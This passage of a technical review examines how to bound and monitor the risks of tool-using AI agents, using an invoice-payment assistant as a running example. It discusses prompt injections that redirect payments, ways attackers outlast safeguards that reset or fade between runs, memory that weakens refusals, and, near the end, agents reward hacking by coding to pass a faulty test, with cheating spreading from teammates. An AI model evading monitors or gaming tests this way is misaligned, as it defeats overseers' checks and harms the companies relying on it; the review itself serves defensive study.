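For any such rule, call k is faulty if the run could still have complied before that call but can't after it. Every run that breaks the rule then contains exactly one faulty call, so

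P(run breaks the rule) = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N

where q_k is the probability that call k is the one that breaks it, and N is the maximum number of calls. The sum is the exact risk, as it was for cascades in which only one model can accept a wrong answer. The per-call approach therefore works for harmful sequences if the judge sees the history and the test cases come with histories from real runs. The company's 3,000 independent test requests had no such histories, so they couldn't have revealed this kind of fault.

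Software can also enforce such rules while the agent runs. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. One of its examples, a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file, is almost identical to the staff-records case. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the program has read a file. It permits everything until the first read, and everything except sending after that.

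Schneider also proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A rule that every supplier must eventually get a reply isn't one, because any unfinished run could still comply. Requiring the reply within 50 steps turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor can't write the reply itself and can only stop the assistant before the limit passes.

Rules about what outsiders can infer are even harder to enforce. Whether a published total reveals someone's salary depends on whether a different salary would have changed the total, and a monitor can't determine this from a single run. It has to enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all publishing after any access to staff records, which also blocks harmless reports.

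Several recent systems apply these ideas to language-model agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes software that adds each proposed tool call to the record of the run and checks whether the extended record still complies with the rules. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested a similar monitor on 280 customer-service tasks, including some requests that the company's written procedures didn't allow.

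| Setup | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedures | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Monitor checks each call against the history | 90% | 98% |

The monitor blocked as many forbidden tasks as the second language model but interfered far less with allowed ones. It was equally effective with a weaker agent, whereas putting the procedures in that agent's prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. Two of the three researchers work at a company that develops such monitors. The benchmark also provides its procedures in a structured form that is easy to turn into rules, which removes much of the work a real company would face.

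*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) provides another comparison, but it offers weaker support than it first appears to. The paper uses 357 recorded runs of simulated office and technical tasks, including some in which an agent reads confidential files, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. Throughout each run, a monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation and 11.8% of the safe ones. A language model that judged each step without memory of earlier steps flagged 52.6% and 38.2%, respectively.

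The monitor also had access to each run's task type, which may explain most of its success. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 technical runs. Flagging every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97% of violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The labels are also doubtful, because they came mostly from the same rules as the monitor's record and didn't depend on what the emails contained. An agent that removed all personal details before sending a summary could still have counted as leaking data.

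### Writing the rules and keeping the record

A check that depends on a run's history needs a record of the relevant parts, and existing records often omit them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to thousands of recorded agent runs. Each rule required approval before a risky type of action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of the runs in which a prompt injection had succeeded, but also 29.3% of the ordinary runs, and 79.2% of ordinary runs in banking tasks.

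There were so many false alarms because these records contained no approvals. The user gave one instruction at the start and had no chance to approve anything later, so the rules flagged every risky action. The records also lacked times and any indication of which actions were reversible. Approvals do appear in a different benchmark, where agents must ask customers before changing a booking or an order. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of those runs.

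More specific rules can make better use of a run's history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs that both read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the payment goes to an account that appears in the past transactions. In the other, the account number appears only in an attacker's email. The payment call alone isn't enough to tell the two runs apart. Compared with flagging every payment, flagging only payments to accounts missing from earlier lookups reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of ordinary banking runs, but the share of successful attacks caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 runs, though false alarms also fell in a set of 700 runs with other models.

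For the invoice assistant, such a rule would require a person to confirm any payment to an account that the company has never used. The record has to be trustworthy, because outsiders who can insert text that the monitor mistakes for a lookup result can make their own account look familiar. In the tests, accepting only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made prevented this. If the assistant has persistent memory, the record must also be kept after the run ends, since the assistant could read staff records in one run on Tuesday and publish them in another on Thursday.

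Some harms are hard to express as rules about tool calls. When Xiao and colleagues applied their monitor to recorded prompt injections, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call. Some only changed what the agent wrote in its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose details all looked legitimate. Catching these attacks requires judging what the text means, which usually takes another model.

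Models that judge whole runs are still unreliable. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared them on six benchmarks, using a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms. The best openly available safety model scored 62.3. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity instead of its verdict scored 80.7, and more refined versions reached 86.2. The classifiers had trained on data from the same benchmarks, so they might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) proposes giving the agent's own model a summary of the risks so far before it chooses each action.

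A company that adopts such checks still needs to know their error rates. Even a monitor that applies its rules perfectly can let data out if the rules omit a way of sending it, and Schneider warns that every such route has to be on the list. If the assistant can also share a folder with a supplier, a rule that covers only publishing and email won't stop it.

### Error rates and severity

Even a judge with the full history usually scores each call 1 or 0, so a wrong bookkeeping code counts as much as a payment to a stranger. Suppose two versions of the invoice assistant each make 10,000 calls a month with the same 0.1% error rate.

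| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty calls per month | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong bookkeeping codes ($20 each to correct) | 10 | 9 |
| Unrecoverable payments to a wrong account ($20,000 each) | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected loss per month** | **$200** | **$20,180** |

Version B loses about 100 times as much on average. A test of 3,000 calls would find about three errors in either version. There is a 74% chance that none of version B's errors would be a wrong payment, and the two versions would then look equally safe.

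Measuring task success can hide the difference too. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls a run a *harmful success* when the agent completes an ordinary task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files. Users may not notice the damage because the task appears to have gone well. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) counts harmful runs and grades the severity of each, with a separate category for behaviour that is technically wrong but does no real harm.

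Usually only a few of an agent's actions are irreversible, so testers can concentrate on those. The invoice assistant makes 20 calls per invoice, but only one requests the payment. Suppose testers ran 3,000 trial invoices, checked every payment request and found no errors. The 3/n rule would then bound the rate of wrong payments at 0.1%, or an average of 0.5 a month for 500 invoices. The union bound over all 20 calls was 10 faulty invoices a month, and it counted minor slips as well as wrong payments. The lower limit requires 60,000 calls instead of 3,000, because each trial invoice takes 20. Testers also have to compare each payment with the original invoice and the supplier's verified bank details. If they checked only the assistant's notes, they would approve a payment that copied an earlier misreading.

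Conformal risk control can bound the expected loss in money, but the bound depends on the largest possible loss, B. With 2,999 held-out payments and no loss on any of them, the lowest bound it can guarantee is B/3,000 per payment. If a wrong payment could cost up to $60,000, that is $20 per payment, or $10,000 a month at 500 payments a month. Limiting each automatic payment to $6,000 would reduce the bound to $1,000 a month without further testing, but a person would have to approve larger invoices. These bounds apply to the average loss, so a single wrong payment could still cost the full $6,000.

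## What happens when the system remembers earlier runs?

The bounds from 3,000 trial invoices treat each invoice as an independent draw. That is reasonable if the assistant starts every invoice from the same state. But an assistant with persistent memory reads notes from its earlier runs, so one bad note can affect hundreds of payments.

Memory across runs is now common. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory, lists ChatGPT, Claude and several agent products among the systems that carry information between sessions. In March, GitHub turned memory on by default for individual subscribers to its coding assistant (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

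### One wrong rule, many payments

Suppose the invoice assistant keeps a file of payment rules. Each run has a 0.1% chance of adding a wrong one, for example that new bank details sent by email need no confirmation. Every later run reads the file, and nobody corrects it. Call each company's copy of the assistant, with its own memory, an installation. The share of installations that hold a wrong rule after 500 runs is then

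1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

A run is exposed if any run before it wrote a wrong rule. For run k the chance is 1 − 0.999^(k−1), and the average over the month is

1 − (1 − 0.999^500) / (500 × 0.001) ≈ 21%

That is an average of about 106 of the 500 invoices. If a wrong rule affected only the run that wrote it, the average would be half an invoice. But hardly any company would see 106. About 61% of installations have no exposed runs in the first month, and the rest average 270.

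The calculation assumes that the memory starts empty and every run is equally likely to write a wrong rule if no earlier run has. Real assistants may write more rules in their first weeks, when every supplier is new. What happens after the first wrong rule doesn't affect the 39%. Exposure to a wrong rule doesn't always cause harm, because a wrong rule about one supplier does no damage to other suppliers' invoices.

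Review and expiry change the figures in different ways:

| Safeguard | Runs exposed in month 1 | Runs exposed in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | over 99% |
| A check before saving stops 90% of wrong rules | 2.5% | 44% |
| Every note expires after 28 days (about 460 runs) | 21% | 37% |
| Every note expires after 100 runs | 9% | 10% |
| A review every 100 runs removes all wrong rules | 5% | 5% |

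The check before saving works best at first, but wrong rules that pass it stay for good, so exposure keeps growing. Expiry and regular review cap this exposure. Expiry also deletes correct rules, which the assistant then has to relearn and may get wrong.

According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, Copilot deletes any stored fact that goes unused for 28 days, but the timer may restart when Copilot validates and uses the fact. If the invoice assistant restarted the timer at every use, a wrong rule that every run reads would never expire.

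GitHub also relies on validation. Its agents store each fact with a citation to the relevant code and check the citation before using the fact. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false facts with irrelevant or non-existent citations, and reports that the agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the entries. Facts about code are unusually easy to check because the agents can read the code itself. For a payment rule, the company would have to supply an equally authoritative source, such as a signed contract or a supplier register that the assistant can't edit.

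### How much one installation can tell a tester

Errors within one run are often correlated, and shared memory also correlates errors across runs. Under the correction used for families of similar test prompts, 1,000 runs with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent runs. Adding more runs hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed one divided by the correlation. If a stored rule fully determines whether the payments are right, the correlation is 1 and the 1,000 runs count as one.

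A thousand separate runs without a fault would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the fault rate by the 3/n rule, whereas a single case without a fault gives 95%. A tester who watches one installation pay 1,000 invoices correctly has therefore learned a lot about fresh mistakes, such as misread digits, but almost nothing about how many other installations have a bad rule in memory.

Testers can do better by checking what the assistant writes into memory as well as what it pays. The assistant could write a wrong rule in any run, so 3,000 runs without one would bound the chance at about 0.1% per run, if the runs are otherwise independent. But at that rate, 39% of installations would have a wrong rule after a month of 500 runs. Showing that no more than 1% would have one takes about 150,000 clean runs, the same number as testing 300 fresh installations for 500 runs each.

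A tester can also freeze the memory and test the assistant on a sample of invoices. Every test run then starts from the same state, and the usual statistics apply to that state until the assistant writes its next note and changes the memory.

### Behaviour that changes as notes accumulate

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed something close to the wrong-rule example. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its past actions and the ratings it received. Every 10 rounds, they gave it the same kind of 10-query safety test. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that the agent had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was a single simulated history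 with an older model, so it shows that one event can have a lasting effect but not how often this happens.

Memories from one kind of task can make an agent less safe on another. Shao and colleagues also had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarize useful strategies. They then tested it on requests for harmful code. The agent had refused 99.4% of these requests before the three rounds, but refused only 54.4% with its strategies in the context. The share of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss.

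A change in an agent's work is easy to mistake for an effect of memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the period before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information rose both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

To separate the two effects, the researchers built up an agent's memory from harmless office messages, saved a copy after every 200 messages, and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. The agent couldn't save anything from the tests. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the agent handled the same request safely without memory. In simulated medical and university offices, the rate of these violations reached 30% to 50% for memory designs that search widely through old notes. It stayed flat, often between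 10% and 20%, for a design that keeps only recent notes. The trend mostly held when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

The violation rates are certainly too high as estimates for ordinary use. One set of test requests consisted of cases that had already caused problems in a pilot, although a random set showed the same trend at lower rates. The language model that judged the responses also over-reported violations. A human reviewer agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that it attributed to memory.

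The judge's mistakes may have contributed to the upward trend. In an audit by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe responses written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it, so its false alarms could also have increased as the memory grew. This makes it less certain that, as the researchers argue, the judge's mistakes don't depend on the amount of memory and so can't explain the trend.

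A second experiment needs no judge, so it avoids this problem. The researchers put dummy passwords in a software agent's files, then searched its outputs, saved files and logs for them. The agent's memory contained a note on how to carry out a routine job, plus up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated notes. More unrelated notes led to more exposed passwords in all seven combinations of model and platform. The rates are rough because each combination had only 20 test jobs. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% (two jobs) on one platform and 30% (six jobs) on the other.

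Reviewing notes for mistakes wouldn't prevent this, since none of the unrelated notes was wrong. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes another effect that such a review wouldn't prevent. The researchers stored notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about costs, and gave agents tasks to which these traits were irrelevant. The notes still changed the settings the agents passed to their tools. Across eight models, settings became worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral. The researchers refined the 105 scenarios to provoke the effect, so it is probably rarer in normal use. In the invoice assistant, a true note that the finance director hates delays could make the assistant more willing to skip a check.

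### When memory reduces errors

Companies use memory because it often improves performance. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents with a memory that grew over a long series of tasks gradually overtook agents without one, and the best design also avoided repeating failed actions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini's success rate in simulated household tasks rose from 54% to 90% when it was given records of earlier runs.

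The benefit can disappear if a model keeps rewriting its notes. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over a memory while they worked through a series of abstract puzzles:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

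Measuring the decline from the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates it. Even so, two of the four models ended 10 points below their accuracy without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points above its own.

Much of the loss in accuracy comes from the model rewriting its own notes. Without memory, GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution provided, it solved only 10 of the 19 after 10 rounds. When it wrote its notes in one pass over the whole set, it still solved all 19. In another test, accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote old notes, 64.0% when it could only add and delete them, and 76.6% when it kept the original records. An invoice assistant should therefore keep its original records of past invoices, even if it also writes summaries.

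*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines which information gets lost when models repeatedly rewrite skills, documents in which an expert explains how to do a kind of task. Six models each rewrote such documents 30 times. They were told to find problems and improve the text, but they couldn't test the result. The success rate of agents that used the documents fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite and 14.6 after the thirtieth.

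To find out why, the researchers asked each model to write its own documents on the same topics ten times. Points in the expert documents that also appeared in all ten versions survived the 30 rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for points that appeared in none. The models had mostly kept what they would have written anyway and dropped what only the expert knew. Restoring the dropped material recovered most of the lost performance on the main benchmark.

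This is worrying for a company's own rules, such as a requirement that one supplier's payments have two signatures, because a model wouldn't come up with them by itself. Thirty blind rewrites are a harsh test, but it is safer to keep such rules in a file that the assistant can read but not change.

Deleting notes can also improve performance. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), an unmanaged library of lessons improved agents' performance on two programming benchmarks by 2.1% on average, and deleting entries added another 4.1%. Agents that perform better can still have the safety problems, because the same notes can help them with invoices and weaken their refusals.

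### Safeguards that reset after each run

Many safeguards track suspicious events only within one run. On Monday, a false invoice might trigger a warning and cause the safeguard to restrict the assistant's permissions. On Tuesday, a new run starts with full permissions and a warning count of zero, but anything the fraudster put into the assistant's memory is still there. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, analyse this mismatch for agents that work through a queue of tasks without supervision.

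Their first result is that a monitor must raise the alarm equally often in two cases if it receives the same information in both, because its alarm depends only on that information. Suppose a payment request is marked as approved by a manager. In the honest case, the manager first refused the payment and later approved it. In the dishonest case, the manager approved it first and later refused it, so the approval is no longer valid. If the monitor receives the same information in both cases and catches 95% of the dishonest requests, it also stops 95% of the honest ones.

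A monitor can't tell good cases from bad ones if everything it sees, over the whole series of runs, has the same distribution in both. Using a more capable model as the monitor doesn't help, and neither does storing the same inputs for longer, but a dated log of refusals would separate the two cases perfectly. The result has a short proof and applies only under this condition. Resetting a safeguard doesn't by itself meet the condition, since the monitor may still see old notes that the assistant has retrieved.

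A natural repair is to carry a risk score from one run to the next and let it fade over time. Suppose the score after a suspicious event is ρ, each quiet run multiplies it by γ, and the software blocks risky actions while the score is at least θ. After k quiet runs the score is ργ^k, so the block ends after

k = ⌊ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1

runs, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 and then 0.39, and the block ends after two runs. With γ = 0.99 it ends after 47, which is about three days of invoices. The wait is the same however long the assistant stays in use, so an attacker only has to be patient.

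Wu and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with the first set of numbers. The fading score stopped every attack that came after one quiet run, but 97.0% of attacks succeeded after two. Another score, which stopped fading once the software detected a broken rule, blocked all attacks after one, two and four quiet runs.

A permanent block has a drawback, because an attacker can trigger it deliberately. In a test where the attacker tried only to trigger the block, the system never completed its full list of tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that lifting a block should require explicit, authenticated clearance. The invoice assistant would therefore need a person available to investigate and restart payments.

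### A limit on unauthorized actions

Wu and colleagues built these ideas into a system called LoopHarness, which keeps its safety records across runs. They prove that the expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ

however many runs the agent makes. Here m is the largest number of irreversible actions in one run. The other two quantities correspond to two kinds of unauthorized action.

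Ordinary software can detect some actions that break a written rule, such as a payment without a valid approval. It counts these actions, along with others linked to evidence of an attack, and stops the agent when the count reaches a budget B. A run may contain up to m such actions before the next check, so the total can exceed B, but it can't exceed B + m − 1. This part of the bound doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

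Other actions satisfy every written rule, but the company wouldn't have wanted them. Only a checking model can catch these. The proof assumes that the checking model detects each run containing such an action with probability at least δ, whatever has happened before, and that every detection stops the agent. The expected number of such runs, up to and including the first one caught, is then at most 1/δ, and each contains at most m actions.

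With one payment per run and a budget of three, the bound is 5 if δ is 50%, 103 if δ is 1%, and 1,003 if δ is 0.1%. The last figure is more than two months of payments. The bound doesn't grow with the number of runs, but it can still be too large to be useful.

The assumption about δ is the weak point, because a payment that follows a wrong stored rule may look exactly like a correct one. If it does, then by the first result the checker stops it no more often than it stops correct payments. If the checker stops one correct payment in 1,000, δ can't be more than 0.1%. Without better evidence, raising δ much would mean stopping correct payments often.

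Nobody has measured δ. Wu and colleagues tested the system against 18 variants of an attack that adapted to the defence, and it stopped at least 50.8% of attempts for each one. That figure fell to 39.2% when the checker used the same model as the agent. They note that these figures don't estimate δ, because they cover all attempts, not just actions that satisfy every written rule.

The proof also holds only if every irreversible action passes through the software that counts such actions and the count never goes down. LoopHarness uses cryptographic codes to detect whether someone has altered its stored records, but the codes can't show whether a note was correct when the assistant wrote it.

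For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues took 200 harmless tasks from an existing benchmark and arranged them in series of 10. They tested five kinds of attack, including reusing an outdated approval, changing stored records after a crash and submitting a completed task again. For each kind, they used 200 attacked series and paired each with a harmless version that differed only in the relevant record.

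| System | Successful attacks | Target tasks completed in harmless series |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Safeguards that reset after each run | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, plus a fading risk score | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| LoopHarness | 0.1% | 96.9% |

The difference is so large partly because of the test's design. Each kind of attack breaks a rule that one part of LoopHarness enforces, using evidence that the simpler systems don't keep. Removing that part brought the attack's success rate back to between 96.0% and 97.5%. The experiment shows that the rules work as intended and that safeguards limited to one run miss these violations, but it doesn't estimate how well LoopHarness would handle attacks its designers hadn't thought of.

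A separate test used attacks that leave evidence within a run, on tasks the researchers had not used for tuning. With safeguards that reset, 2.9% of attacks succeeded within five runs, 6.2% within 10, and still 6.2% within 20. If each set of five runs had carried the same independent risk, about 11% would have succeeded within 20. None of the 485 attacks succeeded against LoopHarness at any length. They came from only 97 groups of related tasks, so counting groups rather than attacks gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of similar groups in which such an attack would succeed.

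## Does a model tested alone behave the same inside a larger system?

The invoice assistant's 0.1% bound comes from 3,000 single requests that testers sent directly to the model. Applying it to the assistant assumes that the model errs no more often once a scaffold writes its prompts and carries out its tool calls. Readers make a similar inference from most published safety scores. Testers usually question the model alone, and readers take its answers as evidence of how an agent built on it will act.

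### From answers to actions

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call this assumption *scaffold-generalization*. They examine tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do, often with a short list of possible answers. A question for the invoice assistant might be: "A supplier emails new bank details. Do you (A) pay the new account or (B) phone the supplier first?" A model that always picks B would get a perfect score.

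Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a working agent differs from this in four ways. Its inputs are long and messy, so the new bank details might be one line among dozens of invoices and emails, with nothing to mark them as important. It isn't limited to A and B, because it builds its own sequence of tool calls. It interacts with its surroundings over many steps. Its internal processing is also different, because the scaffold prompts the model to plan and gives it notes from earlier work.

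Some of the cited evidence shows that tools let an agent do more, but it doesn't measure whether the agent would do something harmful. For example, a model with tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions about time, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%. Other cited studies are more relevant. In some, models usually refused harmful requests in a chat, but agents built on the same models often carried them out. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

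Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and concede that it is still an open empirical question whether scaffold-generalization holds. They accept that good questionnaires may be valid for models that people use only through chat. For agents, they want tests that offer realistic opportunities to misbehave. They suggest trying each test on models that developers have deliberately trained to have the fault it is meant to detect. If a test misses a model known to divert payments, a clean result is only weak evidence that another model doesn't divert them.

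### The same questions, asked through a scaffold

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest direct test of the assumption. Gringras put the same questions to six models from early 2026, directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinions to please them) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

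The first scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The second adds a critic, another call to the same model that reviews the first answer and may prompt a revision. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the results.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras had decided to treat differences of up to 2 percentage points as negligible, and the drops with ReAct and the critic were smaller than that. The 7.3-point drop with map-reduce is about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

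Much of that drop seems to come from a fault in how map-reduce passed on the questions. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice, but the calls that worked on sub-questions rarely received the answer options. In a sample that Gringras traced, half of the original questions had visible options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-question inputs did. The last call, which chose the answer, still received the full question.

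Gringras then gave the options to every call and repeated the test with five models on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. The models answered safely 85.4% of the time when asked directly, 68.1% with ordinary map-reduce and 78.4% with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but the share ranged from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0% for Llama 4. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, so seeing them may not account for all of the improvement.

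A scaffold could lose information in the same way when it processes an invoice instead of a multiple-choice question. If it splits the work into parts, the call that prepares the payment might never receive the rule about confirming new bank details. Gringras recommends checking which instructions reach each call. This takes little effort because software can search the recorded inputs for the rule.

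The form of a question can affect test results more than the scaffold does. When Gringras removed the answer options from a set of multiple-choice sycophancy questions, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and another model scored the free-form ones, so some of the 19.6-point gap may come from the difference in scoring.

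### What the averages hide

The scaffolds affected individual models very differently. The table shows how often each of five models resisted the user's opinion on the sycophancy benchmark.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
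| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
| **All five** | **33.8%** | **34.1%** | **36.0%** | **34.2%** |

Map-reduce changed the overall rate by only 0.4 points, but it lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised it for Llama 4 by 18.8. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant of the five models when asked directly but only third with map-reduce, well behind GPT-5.2. By this measure, a company planning to use map-reduce would have made a poor choice if it had picked Opus 4.6 for its direct score.

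The critic also had larger effects on some measures, which cancel out in the small average. It raised truthfulness from 83.5% to 87.6%, but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. Accuracy rose slightly on questions where the right answer was that the passage didn't contain enough information, so the critic may have made models give that answer too often.

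Another of Gringras's experiments suggests that a scaffold's instructions matter more than its number of calls. All six models answered 300 bias questions through chains of four calls. With minimal instructions, every model's accuracy stayed within 4 points of its baseline. With forceful instructions to look for bias, accuracy fell for all six, from a drop of 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to one of 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). But similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's accuracy on truthfulness questions. An engineer who adds a forceful warning about fraud to the invoice assistant's prompt could therefore improve one kind of decision and make another worse.

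Individual answers may change even when the average stays the same. On a control set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, yet 30.9% of answers switched between right and wrong. A bound on the average error rate could still hold after such a change, but a company that had checked particular types of invoice one by one would have to check them again.

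### Why the evidence cuts both ways

A defender of testing models alone could fairly cite these results. Two common scaffolds hardly changed the average, and much of the harm from the third came from losing part of the question. Models also differed from each other by more than the average effect of any scaffold. Among the five models with complete data, the rate of safe answers when tested directly ranged from 67.0% to 85.2%.

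But these scaffolds were limited. ReAct's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search through the prompt, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the recorded runs. None of the scaffolds had retrieval, persistent memory or any way to affect the outside world, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that reads strangers' emails and sends payments.

A change of less than 2 points could also be large for an agent that is supposed to fail rarely. If the 0.8-point increase with ReAct applied to the invoice assistant in absolute terms, its per-call error rate could rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the union bound for a 20-call invoice would rise from 2% to 18%. If the increase were proportional instead, the error rate would hardly change, because unsafe answers rose only from 24.1% to 24.9%, a relative increase of about 3%. We can't determine from Gringras's data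 which is closer, because the benchmarks have much higher failure rates than the invoice test.

Testers would need about 23,500 independent calls with the scaffold and as many without it to have an 80% chance of directly detecting a doubling in the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. Gringras had about 15,000 calls per setting.

Gringras's experiment also doesn't address Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubt about whether questionnaire answers predict actions. Gringras kept the questionnaires and changed the software around them, so the outcome was always an answer to a question. Gringras describes bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal as proxies, and did not test how scaffolds affect help with weapons, hacking or deception. Sycophancy is perhaps the most relevant of the four to the invoice assistant. A model that gives in to a user's opinions might plausibly also give in to a manager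 who insists that a payment needs no check, but this is untested.

The refusal benchmark comes closest to testing harmful actions, and its results show how a single safety score can mislead. It contains 375 harmless requests and 125 harmful ones. With map-reduce, the average score rose by 8.4 points, and some models refused far fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4's refusal rate on the harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, so the number it failed to refuse tripled.

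### Scaffolds and capability

Many of the invoice assistant's mistakes, such as failing to find the right purchase order, would come from a lack of ability. Starace measured how much a scaffold affects ability in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 of these tasks, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, another wrote a plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

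For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst of three scaffolds differed by 28 points on the harder tasks, excluding runs that a software defect cut short. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points, because the defect mainly affected the scaffolds that did better. The 28-point figure could be too high if the defect was more common on difficult tasks. Both figures exaggerate the gap because they compare the highest and lowest of three noisy scores.

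More capable models did not reliably depend less on their scaffolds, although Starace had predicted they would. On the harder tasks, the gap was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus 4.7 had a larger gap than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 (28 points against 22, excluding the defective runs). Better models therefore won't necessarily solve this problem.

Some of the difference between the scaffolds may come from their tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. This matters to a researcher who wants to know why one scaffold works better, but less to a company, which will deploy the scaffold and its tools together. If the company replaces either, the old success rate may be off by many points even though the model hasn't changed.

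### When agents see each other's work

Other agents can change a model's behaviour too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in automated grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

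The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the 17 experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them may not be meaningful.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
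| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another copy of the same model, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

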